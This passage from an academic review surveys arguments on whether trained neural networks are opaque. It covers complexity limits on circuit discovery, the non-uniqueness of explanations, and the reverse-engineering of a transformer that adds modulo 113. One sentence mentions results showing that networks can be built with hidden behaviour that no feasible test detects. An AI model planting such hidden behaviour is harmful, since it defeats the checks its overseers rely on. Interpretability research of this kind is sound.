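A referee objected to Boge that researchers can associate particular units in image-recognition networks with edges or colours, so perhaps a trained network has an internal model of the patterns in its data, and people could learn from it. Boge replies that models are tools which conscious agents use to think about something. He doubts that networks are such agents, and concludes that the internal model "is literally nowhere" unless scientists construct it. This looks more like a decision about how to use the word "model" than a limit on what people can find out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability need internal states that carry information and affect the output, and Boge's view allows for such states. Discoveries about the inside of a network therefore couldn't refute him on this point, but his argument also gives no reason to expect that researchers will fail to make them.

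*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) takes a middle position. It agrees that a generic network, built with little theory, falls short of representing its subject scientifically. But it argues that a network can gain representational content indirectly when scientists choose its architecture for theoretical reasons, as they sometimes do. If so, how much a network's internal states mean depends partly on who designed it and why.

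### Levels, degrees and size

Hajo Greif argued in 2022 that philosophers had been looking for opacity at the wrong level. Like San Pedro, he thinks transparency comes in degrees, but he adds that a model can be clear at one level and obscure at another. He contrasts computer programs with a machine that the economist Bill Phillips built around 1950, in which water running through tubes and valves represented money moving through an economy. Someone looking at the machine could match its working parts to parts of the economy. A computer program can model almost anything, so people can't tell from its algorithm which of its parts correspond to which parts of the world, and they have to establish this separately. Greif concludes that by better understanding a network's computations, scientists might learn a lot about the network but nothing about what it models.

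Greif reserves Humphreys's word "essential" for the opacity of problems that have no analytic solution, where the only way to learn how a system develops is to compute each state in turn. He argues that essential opacity has a meaning only in these cases, and even here he denies that it sets a limit for every possible agent. A computation that simply has too many steps to follow, as in a computer-assisted proof, is not essentially opaque on his account. A trained network does not obviously belong among the essentially opaque cases, because it is already an explicit formula, and running it means evaluating the formula once. The evaluation is hard to follow because it is long. Training fits Greif's description better, since nobody has a general formula that gives a large network's final weights from its starting weights and its data.

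Søgaard used this difference between running and training to define two kinds of opacity. A network has *inference opacity* when expert humans cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has *training opacity* when they cannot, on inspection, say how in general the data led to its parameters. To find what causes each kind, Søgaard examined five properties that other authors had blamed: networks are large, work with continuous values, are nonlinear, have parameters without assigned meanings, and learn from small batches of data in a particular order. He tests a property by adding it to a small model that everyone finds clear and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

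Most of the suspected causes of opacity do not produce it on their own. The rule "red cylinders and blue boxes count as 1, red boxes and blue cylinders as 0" is nonlinear but easy to understand. A rule about people taller than a certain height uses continuous values and is also easy to understand. Parameters without assigned meanings resemble the compound quantities that scientists routinely use, such as mass as shorthand for volume times density. But adding a million nested conditions makes even a simple rule-based program impossible to follow. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference opacity and suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model has it.

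A network with only two parameters would have no inference opacity, but it would still have training opacity if it had been trained on millions of examples in a random order that nobody recorded. Søgaard exempts learning methods that reach the same result whatever the order from training opacity. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) has since added *update opacity*, a kind of inference opacity that arises when developers change a model already in use.

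Søgaard's result about size needs a qualification, because something too long to check can still have a short explanation, as merge sort does. A large model is opaque because it has no short and accurate description, or because nobody has found one. Søgaard comes close to this point when he notes that some problems have no sparse solutions. He proposes looking for smaller models that approximate a network, and trading their size against their faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the network does. Researchers can remove 19 out of 20 parameters from some networks with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 parameters in a network that started with a million.

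The words "on inspection" also narrow Søgaard's definitions. A network can be opaque on inspection even if a team later explains it through two years of experiments. He thinks complexity is the only obstacle to explaining what happens inside a network.

### Opacity that does not come from the agent

Burrell and Søgaard both explain opacity by something that people lack, such as skill, memory or attention. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from an agent's limitations or vary with them, so those limitations do not explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. If he is right, perfect memory and endless patience would not help scientists overcome this kind of opacity. His view goes further than that of Humphreys, who defined essential opacity by the nature of the agent.

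No agent that could exist in the physical universe could check every path of a program with 2³⁰⁰ paths, but only because it would lack the time and memory. To show that opacity can exist independently of any agent's limitations, Alvarado needs examples with elements that even an agent with unlimited time and memory could not know.

Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar claim about training in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They argue that training involves *learning opacity*, which they define as a lack of understanding of how the weights develop and of the phenomena that appear along the way. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent and points out that students in a first course often write their own version of it. Stein and Raidl agree that researchers have full access to the rule, the data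 and every intermediate weight. They therefore argue that the opacity must come from training itself, and they identify three properties of training that also make ecosystems and the weather hard to understand.

One kind of opacity is sensitivity to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same network twice, drawing the starting weights at random from bell-shaped distributions that differed only in their spread. One run made progress and the other did not. Stein and Raidl infer that even experts can rarely predict how a method of choosing the starting weights will affect training, and that the choice is often guesswork.

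This example supports them less well than it seems to. Take a network whose units replace negative sums with zero. If each unit has n inputs and the random weights have variance v, the mean square of the signal changes by a factor of about

n × v / 2

from one layer to the next. With v = 2/n the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size. With v = 1/n it is one half, and after 30 layers the mean square is about a billionth of what it was. He and colleagues derived their successful setting from this calculation. So the result that looked like a case of unpredictability has an explanation that fits on one line, and engineers have used it ever since.

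The second property is feedback. The update to each weight depends on the gradient of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, and every update changes the gradient again. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why nobody has a tractable theory of how the individual weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of vague concepts, designs that favour the researcher's own method, statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold, and results that others cannot reproduce. These obstacles are real, but several are faults in current practice that better experiments would reduce.

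Training is also sensitive to data. In a study by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data also matters. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that how well a network recognised irregular shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it had first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Stein and Raidl leave open whether this sensitivity prevents general explanations of training, because they know of no study that has tested this.

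Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from a lack of access or from "cognitive limitation". Removing the three properties would change how networks learn, so some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". But people can overcome a difficulty even when its source remains. In one of Stein and Raidl's own examples, foxes and rabbits continually affect each other's numbers, and nobody can derive the fate of each animal, but ecologists can describe the two populations with a pair of equations. They mention this in a footnote, and they end by recommending that researchers seek a suitably coarse description of training.

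### Whether unpredictable means unknowable

*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes a stronger claim about training. It argues that people design architectures and loss functions with ideas they can state beforehand, but that optimisation is a "regime of essential opacity". According to the paper, nobody can foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find, and researchers understand only afterwards which features a network has learned. One of its examples is grokking, in which some small networks suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

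Humphreys's definition of essential opacity has no time limit, so it excludes anything researchers come to understand later. Being unable to foresee a result is therefore a different problem from being unable ever to know it. It still matters to designers, who have less control than the word "design" suggests, as *The Opacity of Descent* also concludes.

A formula that Stein and Raidl use to illustrate sensitivity makes the difference exact. Biologists use it as a simple model of a population:

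xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Starting from 0.51, ten steps lead to about 0.530. Starting from 0.52, they lead to about 0.996. Someone who knew the starting value only to the nearest hundredth could not predict the tenth value at all. Now write x as sin²θ. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step simply doubles the angle, and

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ₀)

This is a complete solution. It also explains the sensitivity, because ten doublings multiply any error in the starting angle by 1,024. The process is fully understood, even though no one can predict it from imprecise measurements. For a network, this imprecision is avoidable, because a computer can store the starting weights exactly.

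Nobody has a formula like this for a large network, and there may not be one, but researchers have found regularities. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as ½λw², where λ, the sharpness, measures how strongly the curve bends. A step of gradient descent then multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. If λ is greater than 2/η, the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, farther each time. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at λ = 21 each jump is 10 per cent longer than the last. By classical theory, engineers should therefore keep the sharpness below the limit. In real networks, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling over the longer run. Work on the July 2026 ICML programme reports the same pattern for a family of related training methods.

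Few people expected this, which supports *The Opacity of Descent*. But now that researchers know about it, they can expect it in the next network. Cohen (2025) concludes in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* that existing optimisation theory does not apply to deep learning, but that a different kind of theory is possible. A 2026 tutorial at the same conference, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, found that some simple ideas explain many of the choices engineers make in training, while other important practices remain unexplained. This is roughly what one would expect if training is opaque because researchers have only part of a theory of it.

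Perhaps no theory will ever predict which features a particular network will learn, and people will have to train it to find out. Even so, they could study the trained network.

### What the authors are committed to

None of these authors shows that knowing how a network works would lead to a contradiction. Alvarado comes closest to the logical reading of "impossible", and several others make no claim about what is impossible in principle.

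| Author | Reading of "impossible" | Finding that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Human limits, for large and useful systems; no in-principle claim about secrecy or lack of skill | A large, useful system with an accurate explanation that a person can follow |
| Alvarado and Humphreys | No in-principle claim in the term "representational opacity" itself | For a given network, internal states that match properties people can describe |
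| Zednik | Present means; no in-principle claim | For a given system and stakeholder, a technique that supplies the elements the stakeholder needs |
| Creel | Human limits for tracing every step; no in-principle claim about a network's algorithm | Identification of the algorithm that a large trained network carries out |
| *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* | Impossible because of how the algorithm arose, whoever the agent is | A single deep network whose algorithm somebody has worked out |
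| Alvarado | Beyond human limits and close to the logical reading, for some cases | Proof that an agent with more time, memory or skill would know the elements in those cases |
| Boge | Present means; no in-principle claim | An unexpected discovery by an unsupervised network, followed by a prompt account of the features it used |
| Greif | Human limits, where a problem has no analytic solution | An analytic solution, or a level at which people can grasp everything relevant |
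| Søgaard | Human limits for inference; present means for training, where nobody kept the record | A very large model with no short description that people can nevertheless explain |
| Stein and Raidl | Possibly irreducible, and not because of human limits; they do not claim a contradiction | A theory that anticipates the course of training and leaves the three properties in place |
| *The Opacity of Descent* | Called "essential", but the argument concerns foresight | A theory that predicts, before training, what kind of solution a network will reach |

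## Mathematical limits on explaining a network

Failed attempts to explain a network leave open whether better tools could succeed. A proof that the network has no explanation short enough for a person to learn would settle the question. Mathematicians and computer scientists have results that bear on whether a short explanation exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether there is only one. A network might have a short explanation that no computer could find in a feasible time, or several that are easy to find but conflict.

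### Whether a short description exists

Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 100 inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways of doing this. Now choose any language in which a description is a string of zeros and ones, and in which each string describes at most one way of labelling the inputs. The number of strings shorter than 90 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁰ − 1

so fewer than 2⁹⁰ labellings can have a description that short. That is less than one in 1,024 of the total. For the others, no description is much shorter than a plain list of the 100 answers.

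This limit would hold even for a being with unlimited memory, attention and time, because there are too few short strings to describe every labelling. But the argument applies to labellings picked at random, which is not how training produces them.

There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and almost every possible way of sorting them into two classes would take about 10²³⁶ bits to describe. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each describes one way of sorting them in 3.2 million bits. Any network small enough to store is therefore already a very short description of its own behaviour, and the important question is whether a much shorter one exists.

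Success on new inputs is a reason to expect some regularity. If the right answers to the 100 inputs were coin flips, a network trained on 50 of them would get about 25 of the other 50 right. Its chance of getting at least 48 right would be about one in 880 billion, so a network that does this has almost certainly learned a pattern. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more broadly that networks generalise to the extent that they learn structure which the training data inherited from the world. They equate structure with compressibility.

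A network trained on random labels comes closer to a random draw. It may memorise its examples, but it has nothing to generalise from. If it reproduces a million coin flips, its weights and the list of inputs together describe those flips. By the same counting, the chance that the flips have any description shorter than 999,990 bits is less than 1 in 1,024. People might still understand how the network works. If it behaved like a look-up table, someone could learn how it retrieves a label without learning the million labels.

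A general result that Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s makes it hard to prove that a particular network has no short description. Suppose that any computer program can serve as a description. Then for every consistent system of axioms there is some length L such that nobody can use the axioms to prove, of any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than L. This is so even though almost all very long strings have no description that short. The obstacle disappears if the programs must finish within a fixed time, since one could then, in principle, try them all.

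The logical reading of "impossible" requires a kind of fact that no general procedure can establish. Chaitin's theorem identifies one, namely that a given explanation is the shortest possible, but people can explain a network without knowing this.

A short description can also fail to explain. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that people understand a subject better when they can generate more information about it from less stored information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a close link between understanding and compression, but point out that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. A training program is an even better example. Lillicrap and Kording write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network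 that learns to recognise objects. A program not much longer, together with the training data and the random starting weights, determines every final weight, but nobody can learn from reading it how the trained network distinguishes cats from dogs.

### Whether people could understand it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with the concepts people understand. People might learn some of the network's unfamiliar concepts through effort or good teaching. Others might be *alien concepts*, which affect the network's computation but which nobody could translate into human terms. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts are absent or unimportant. The strong form says that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, and the weak form says that they can understand most of it. Applied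 to neural networks, the conjecture implies that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on some version of the principle. Researchers in the field want to extract explanations from networks and give them to people. If most of the concepts that matter were alien, it is unclear how researchers could do this, so a disproof of even the weak principle should make them reconsider what they work on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers, and until somebody does, it is hard to say what would refute it.

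The field may depend on the principle less than they suggest. A researcher who wants to know whether a loan system uses applicants' postcodes needs to understand only one part of the network, and could succeed even if most of the rest were incomprehensible to humans. Explaining a whole network is more ambitious, and does seem to require something like the weak principle.

The strong principle also allows people enough time, memory devices and other tools. An explanation that took 10,000 years to learn would satisfy it, even though the network would still be opaque on the human-limits reading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other, and hope for a similar theorem about explanation. But someone can simulate a process without understanding it, as Beisbart's super-scientist Susan could go through every operation and still not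 see why it produced the result.

Lillicrap and Kording were much less hopeful. They thought meaningful understanding had so far always required a compact description, and doubted that networks trained on complicated tasks have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expected any small set to leave out a great deal. They reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

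They attribute this to the world's complexity. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that knows about balloons has to store these facts because no general principle yields them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

The figure of 100,000 parameters was the best that compression methods had readily achieved by 2019, so it is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. A person could also read that many numbers in 28 hours, at one parameter a second, and a megabyte of text is about as long as a long novel. People fail to understand the compressed network because the numbers mean nothing to them, not because there are too many.

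The balloon argument is stronger, but it mainly concerns the facts a network stores. People can understand how a dictionary works without knowing all its entries. If a network uses much the same method to store and retrieve millions of facts, a short description of that method and a long index might be enough to explain it. If each fact has its own mechanism, Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism is justified. They left open whether people might one day understand an ImageNet network, whether only superhuman systems might manage it, or whether it might be impossible, and they suggested looking for a proof of impossibility.

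### How hard explanations are to find

Complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, is one place to look for such a proof. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used it to compare three kinds of model that take a list of yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no decision. A decision diagram is a flow chart of questions about the features, and a decision tree is a special case. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The third kind is a multilayer network. They asked how fast a computer could answer four questions about a decision:

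- *Minimum change:* can flipping at most k features change the decision?
- *Smallest sufficient reason:* do any k or fewer features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
- *Checking a reason:* do these particular features guarantee the decision?
- *Counting completions:* given values for some features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes?

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
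|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The running time of a polynomial-time method grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is feasible. In an NP problem, finding a solution may be slow, but we can check one in polynomial time. For instance, if somebody names the features to flip, we can run the network and see whether the decision changes. NP-complete problems are the hardest NP problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every NP problem. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

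A "no" answer to a coNP problem is easy to check, since a single counterexample shows that a set of features does not guarantee a decision. Some problems in Σ₂ᵖ would still look as hard as NP problems do now, even if we could solve any NP problem instantly. #P problems involve counting solutions, which experts believe is harder still.

Multilayer networks are hard to question because they can imitate logic. If x is 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(1 − x, 0) acts as NOT. A unit that computes

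max(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), 0)

acts as AND, because it gives 1 only when all n inputs are 1. With such units, anyone can quickly turn a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Take an input for which this network outputs 0, and ask whether an empty set of features is a sufficient reason. The answer is yes only if the output is 0 for every input, which means that the formula can never be true. Testing formulas for this is a standard coNP-complete problem, so a fast way to check reasons in every network would also be a fast way to test every formula.

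Trying every case quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. To check this way that the values of 20 out of 100 binary features guarantee a decision, a computer would have to go through all 2⁸⁰ combinations of the other 80. At a billion combinations per second, this would take about 38 million years.

Barceló and colleagues conclude that by this measure decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks, and so are perceptrons, except on counting questions. They also show that, for a restricted class of networks and under a further unproved assumption, the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

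Barceló and colleagues' table shows why computational hardness should not be equated with opacity. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people regard as especially easy to understand. Anyone can follow a small tree from the first question to the decision, and a large tree one path at a time. The counting problem is #P-complete for perceptrons, which are only weighted sums. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they list its focus on the worst case as a limitation.

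Some of the hard cases involve inputs that would never occur in practice, but leaving these out does not make the questions easier in general, because recognising them can be just as hard. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that consider only realistic inputs, as judged by a second model. If the second model is a multilayer network, it determines how hard the questions are, even when the model that makes the decisions is a perceptron.

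### Finding circuits

Questions about input features leave the inside of the network alone. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find circuits, which they define as sets of neurons. They distinguish *local* questions, about known inputs, from *global* ones, about every possible input. For multilayer networks, their main results were:

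- *Sufficient circuit:* finding a set of at most u neurons that gives the network's output without the others is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs.
- *Ablation:* finding at most u neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-complete for one input.
- *Patching:* finding at most k neurons that make the network give a different input's output, when they receive their activations from that input, is NP-complete for a known set of inputs.
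- *Necessary circuit:* finding at most k neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.
- *Robustness:* checking that the output survives the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a chosen set is coNP-complete for one input.

A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 neurons, too many to try them all. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out, on standard assumptions, several kinds of fast approximation for many of these problems, including methods guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

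A computer can answer some useful questions about a network quickly. It can find every neuron that is active above a threshold for one set of inputs and below it for another, such as pictures with and without faces. It can also find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which gives the right output for an input and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to the circuit. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 removals, but the resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Checking robustness is manageable if the chosen set of neurons is small.

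Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A well-known method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why some circuits have superfluous parts, and why some match the network on the test inputs but not on others.

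### From hard problems to opaque networks

Assuming the usual conjectures of complexity theory, these theorems rule out a fast method that works for *every* network. The proofs rely on networks built to encode hard problems, and networks trained on photographs or text may be easier to explain. Problems that are hard in the worst case can often be solved in practice. For example, engineers routinely solve large instances of the NP-complete problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate local circuit questions into this form and use the same software.

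They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weaker than a theorem, since it shows only that current methods often fail on trained networks, and better ones might succeed. Work on better methods continues, including *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Some results in cryptography do go beyond the worst case. They show that, under standard assumptions, someone can deliberately build a network with hidden behaviour that no feasible test would detect, but they do not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

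Unlike the limits of human memory, computational hardness affects every realistic agent, including any machine. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) claimed that an "intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness" remains even after researchers have overcome many other obstacles to understanding circuits. The 2025 paper on circuit discovery, which shares an author, notes that this earlier work modelled biological networks as general graphs and so cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial ones. But its own results are of the same kind, and they seem to support Alvarado's view that some opacity does not depend on the agent.

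These results do not support the logical reading, however. A network has finitely many sets of neurons, so an agent with unlimited time could try them all. Hardness is also a property of a whole family of problems as their size grows, so it does not rule out finding the smallest circuit in one particular network by luck or insight.

An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest one. Mathematicians accept proofs without knowing whether shorter ones exist, and a circuit of 25 neurons may be as informative as one of 20. A researcher with a candidate circuit for a known input can quickly check whether it gives the right output by running it. The theorems are more worrying for claims about all possible inputs, because even checking a candidate circuit is then hard in general. A researcher who has explained a network's behaviour on a million test sentences may have no feasible way to prove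 that the explanation holds for every other sentence.

### Whether there is only one explanation

Even if a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, another researcher may find a different one that does so equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one case, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", the function in Boge's example.

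Researchers first searched a network for circuits that still gave the right answers when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, requiring the gates to fit the activations at every step. An average of about 536 interpretations per circuit met this requirement, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms:

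(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change to the neurons, and checking whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

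As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matchings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They warn that these networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

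Eighty-five circuits can each be sufficient to produce the same behaviour without contradicting one another. A conflict arises only if somebody claims that one of them is *the* mechanism the network uses. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible when they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments.

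Further evidence can sometimes show which algorithm a network uses. In Boge's small network, each of the two middle units has the same activation for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second algorithm needs an intermediate step that distinguishes these inputs, which the middle units cannot do. The first algorithm fits, because one unit is positive when at least one input is 1 and the other is positive only when both inputs are 1.

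This exclusion is possible because the network discards information. If a layer has different activations for every input, an unrestricted mathematical function can recover the input from them and then calculate any intermediate step an algorithm requires. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same outputs if the functions connecting the two are unrestricted. A perfect match then shows nothing about how the network works, since the connecting function may be performing the algorithm's calculations itself. Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only simple functions, often linear ones, but they then need evidence that networks represent information that simply.

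Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one true explanation, given by its learned internal structures. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations layer by layer, so giving the same outputs is not enough. This requirement rules out many rival explanations, but researchers still have to decide which differences in activation to ignore. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals.

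Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists can learn both, and few would call a pendulum unknowable because it can be described in two ways. An agent with unlimited time could likewise list every circuit, matching and activation in a network. But it might still have no reason to call one of the circuits or matchings the explanation, and more memory or computing power would not provide one.

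## Experiments that reverse-engineer small networks

A single counterexample would refute the claim that every trained network is essentially opaque. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* came close to this claim in holding that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops autonomously during training. Researchers can test this by training a network on a task without specifying a method, then trying to work out the algorithm it learned. Small networks suit the test because an experimenter can run them on every possible input and remove any part to see what changes. A classic example is a network trained to do addition on a clock face.

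### How a network learned to add

The result of modular addition is the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, four hours after ten is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

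The network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer first replaces each input symbol with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Attention heads then mix the lists of different symbols, in proportions that depend on the symbols, and a layer of ordinary units processes the mixture. This network then scored each of the 113 possible answers and output the one with the highest score. It had four attention heads, 512 units and, based on its published dimensions, about 227,000 weights.

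Training had arranged the numbers around circles. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, the embedding of a number a contained close approximations to

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle after a turn through the angle wa. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and trigonometry has formulas for that:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

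sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and units compute these two quantities approximately. The output weights for each possible answer c contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), so the score that one frequency gives to c is

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only if p divides a + b − c, and then c is the right answer.

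For p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the score of c is cos(2π(9 − c)/7). The right answer, c = 2, scores cos(2π) = 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score about 0.62, while 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

When the modulus is 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores.

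### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues checked their description of the network against its weights, activations and outputs. If the description was correct, the weights that lead from the 512 units to the scores would consist almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, and the remainder was in fact less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. The scores for all pairs and all answers make up a table of more than 1.4 million numbers, and a sum of five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in it.

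The strongest evidence came from ablation, in which researchers remove part of a network's computation and measure the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much larger. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts that the account leaves out slightly harmed performance. When the researchers deleted the ten directions in which the units represent the waves (a cosine and a sine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss of about 4.73 for a network that gives every answer the same probability.

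Their account of the individual units was less complete. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 fit the formula less well. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

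### Watching the algorithm form

These networks also show grokking, the sudden improvement that *The Opacity of Descent* gave as an example of an outcome that nobody can foresee. The network got every training example right early on, but failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues used the finished algorithm to define two progress measures, which track how much of it exists at each moment of training:

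- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the scores keep only the waves at the key frequencies. It falls when those waves alone can solve the task.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the scores lose those waves. It rises when the network comes to depend on them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the algorithm was already forming. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the network lost what it had memorised, and its test performance finally jumped.

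The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The wave algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok.

This reduces what Søgaard called training opacity, because a change that looked abrupt and mysterious has a gradual cause that researchers can measure. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues mention a way to avoid this for modular addition. One can calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the largest, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies a particular network will use.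 Someone who has understood one of these networks can therefore track the algorithm as it forms in another.

But they could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures do not explain why one run settled on frequency 14 and another on frequency 2. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Vikrant Varma and colleagues later explained grokking, in 2023, as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted and then observed two effects that nobody had reported. A network that has grokked can lose the ability it gained, and a network can improve late but only partially.

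### A second algorithm

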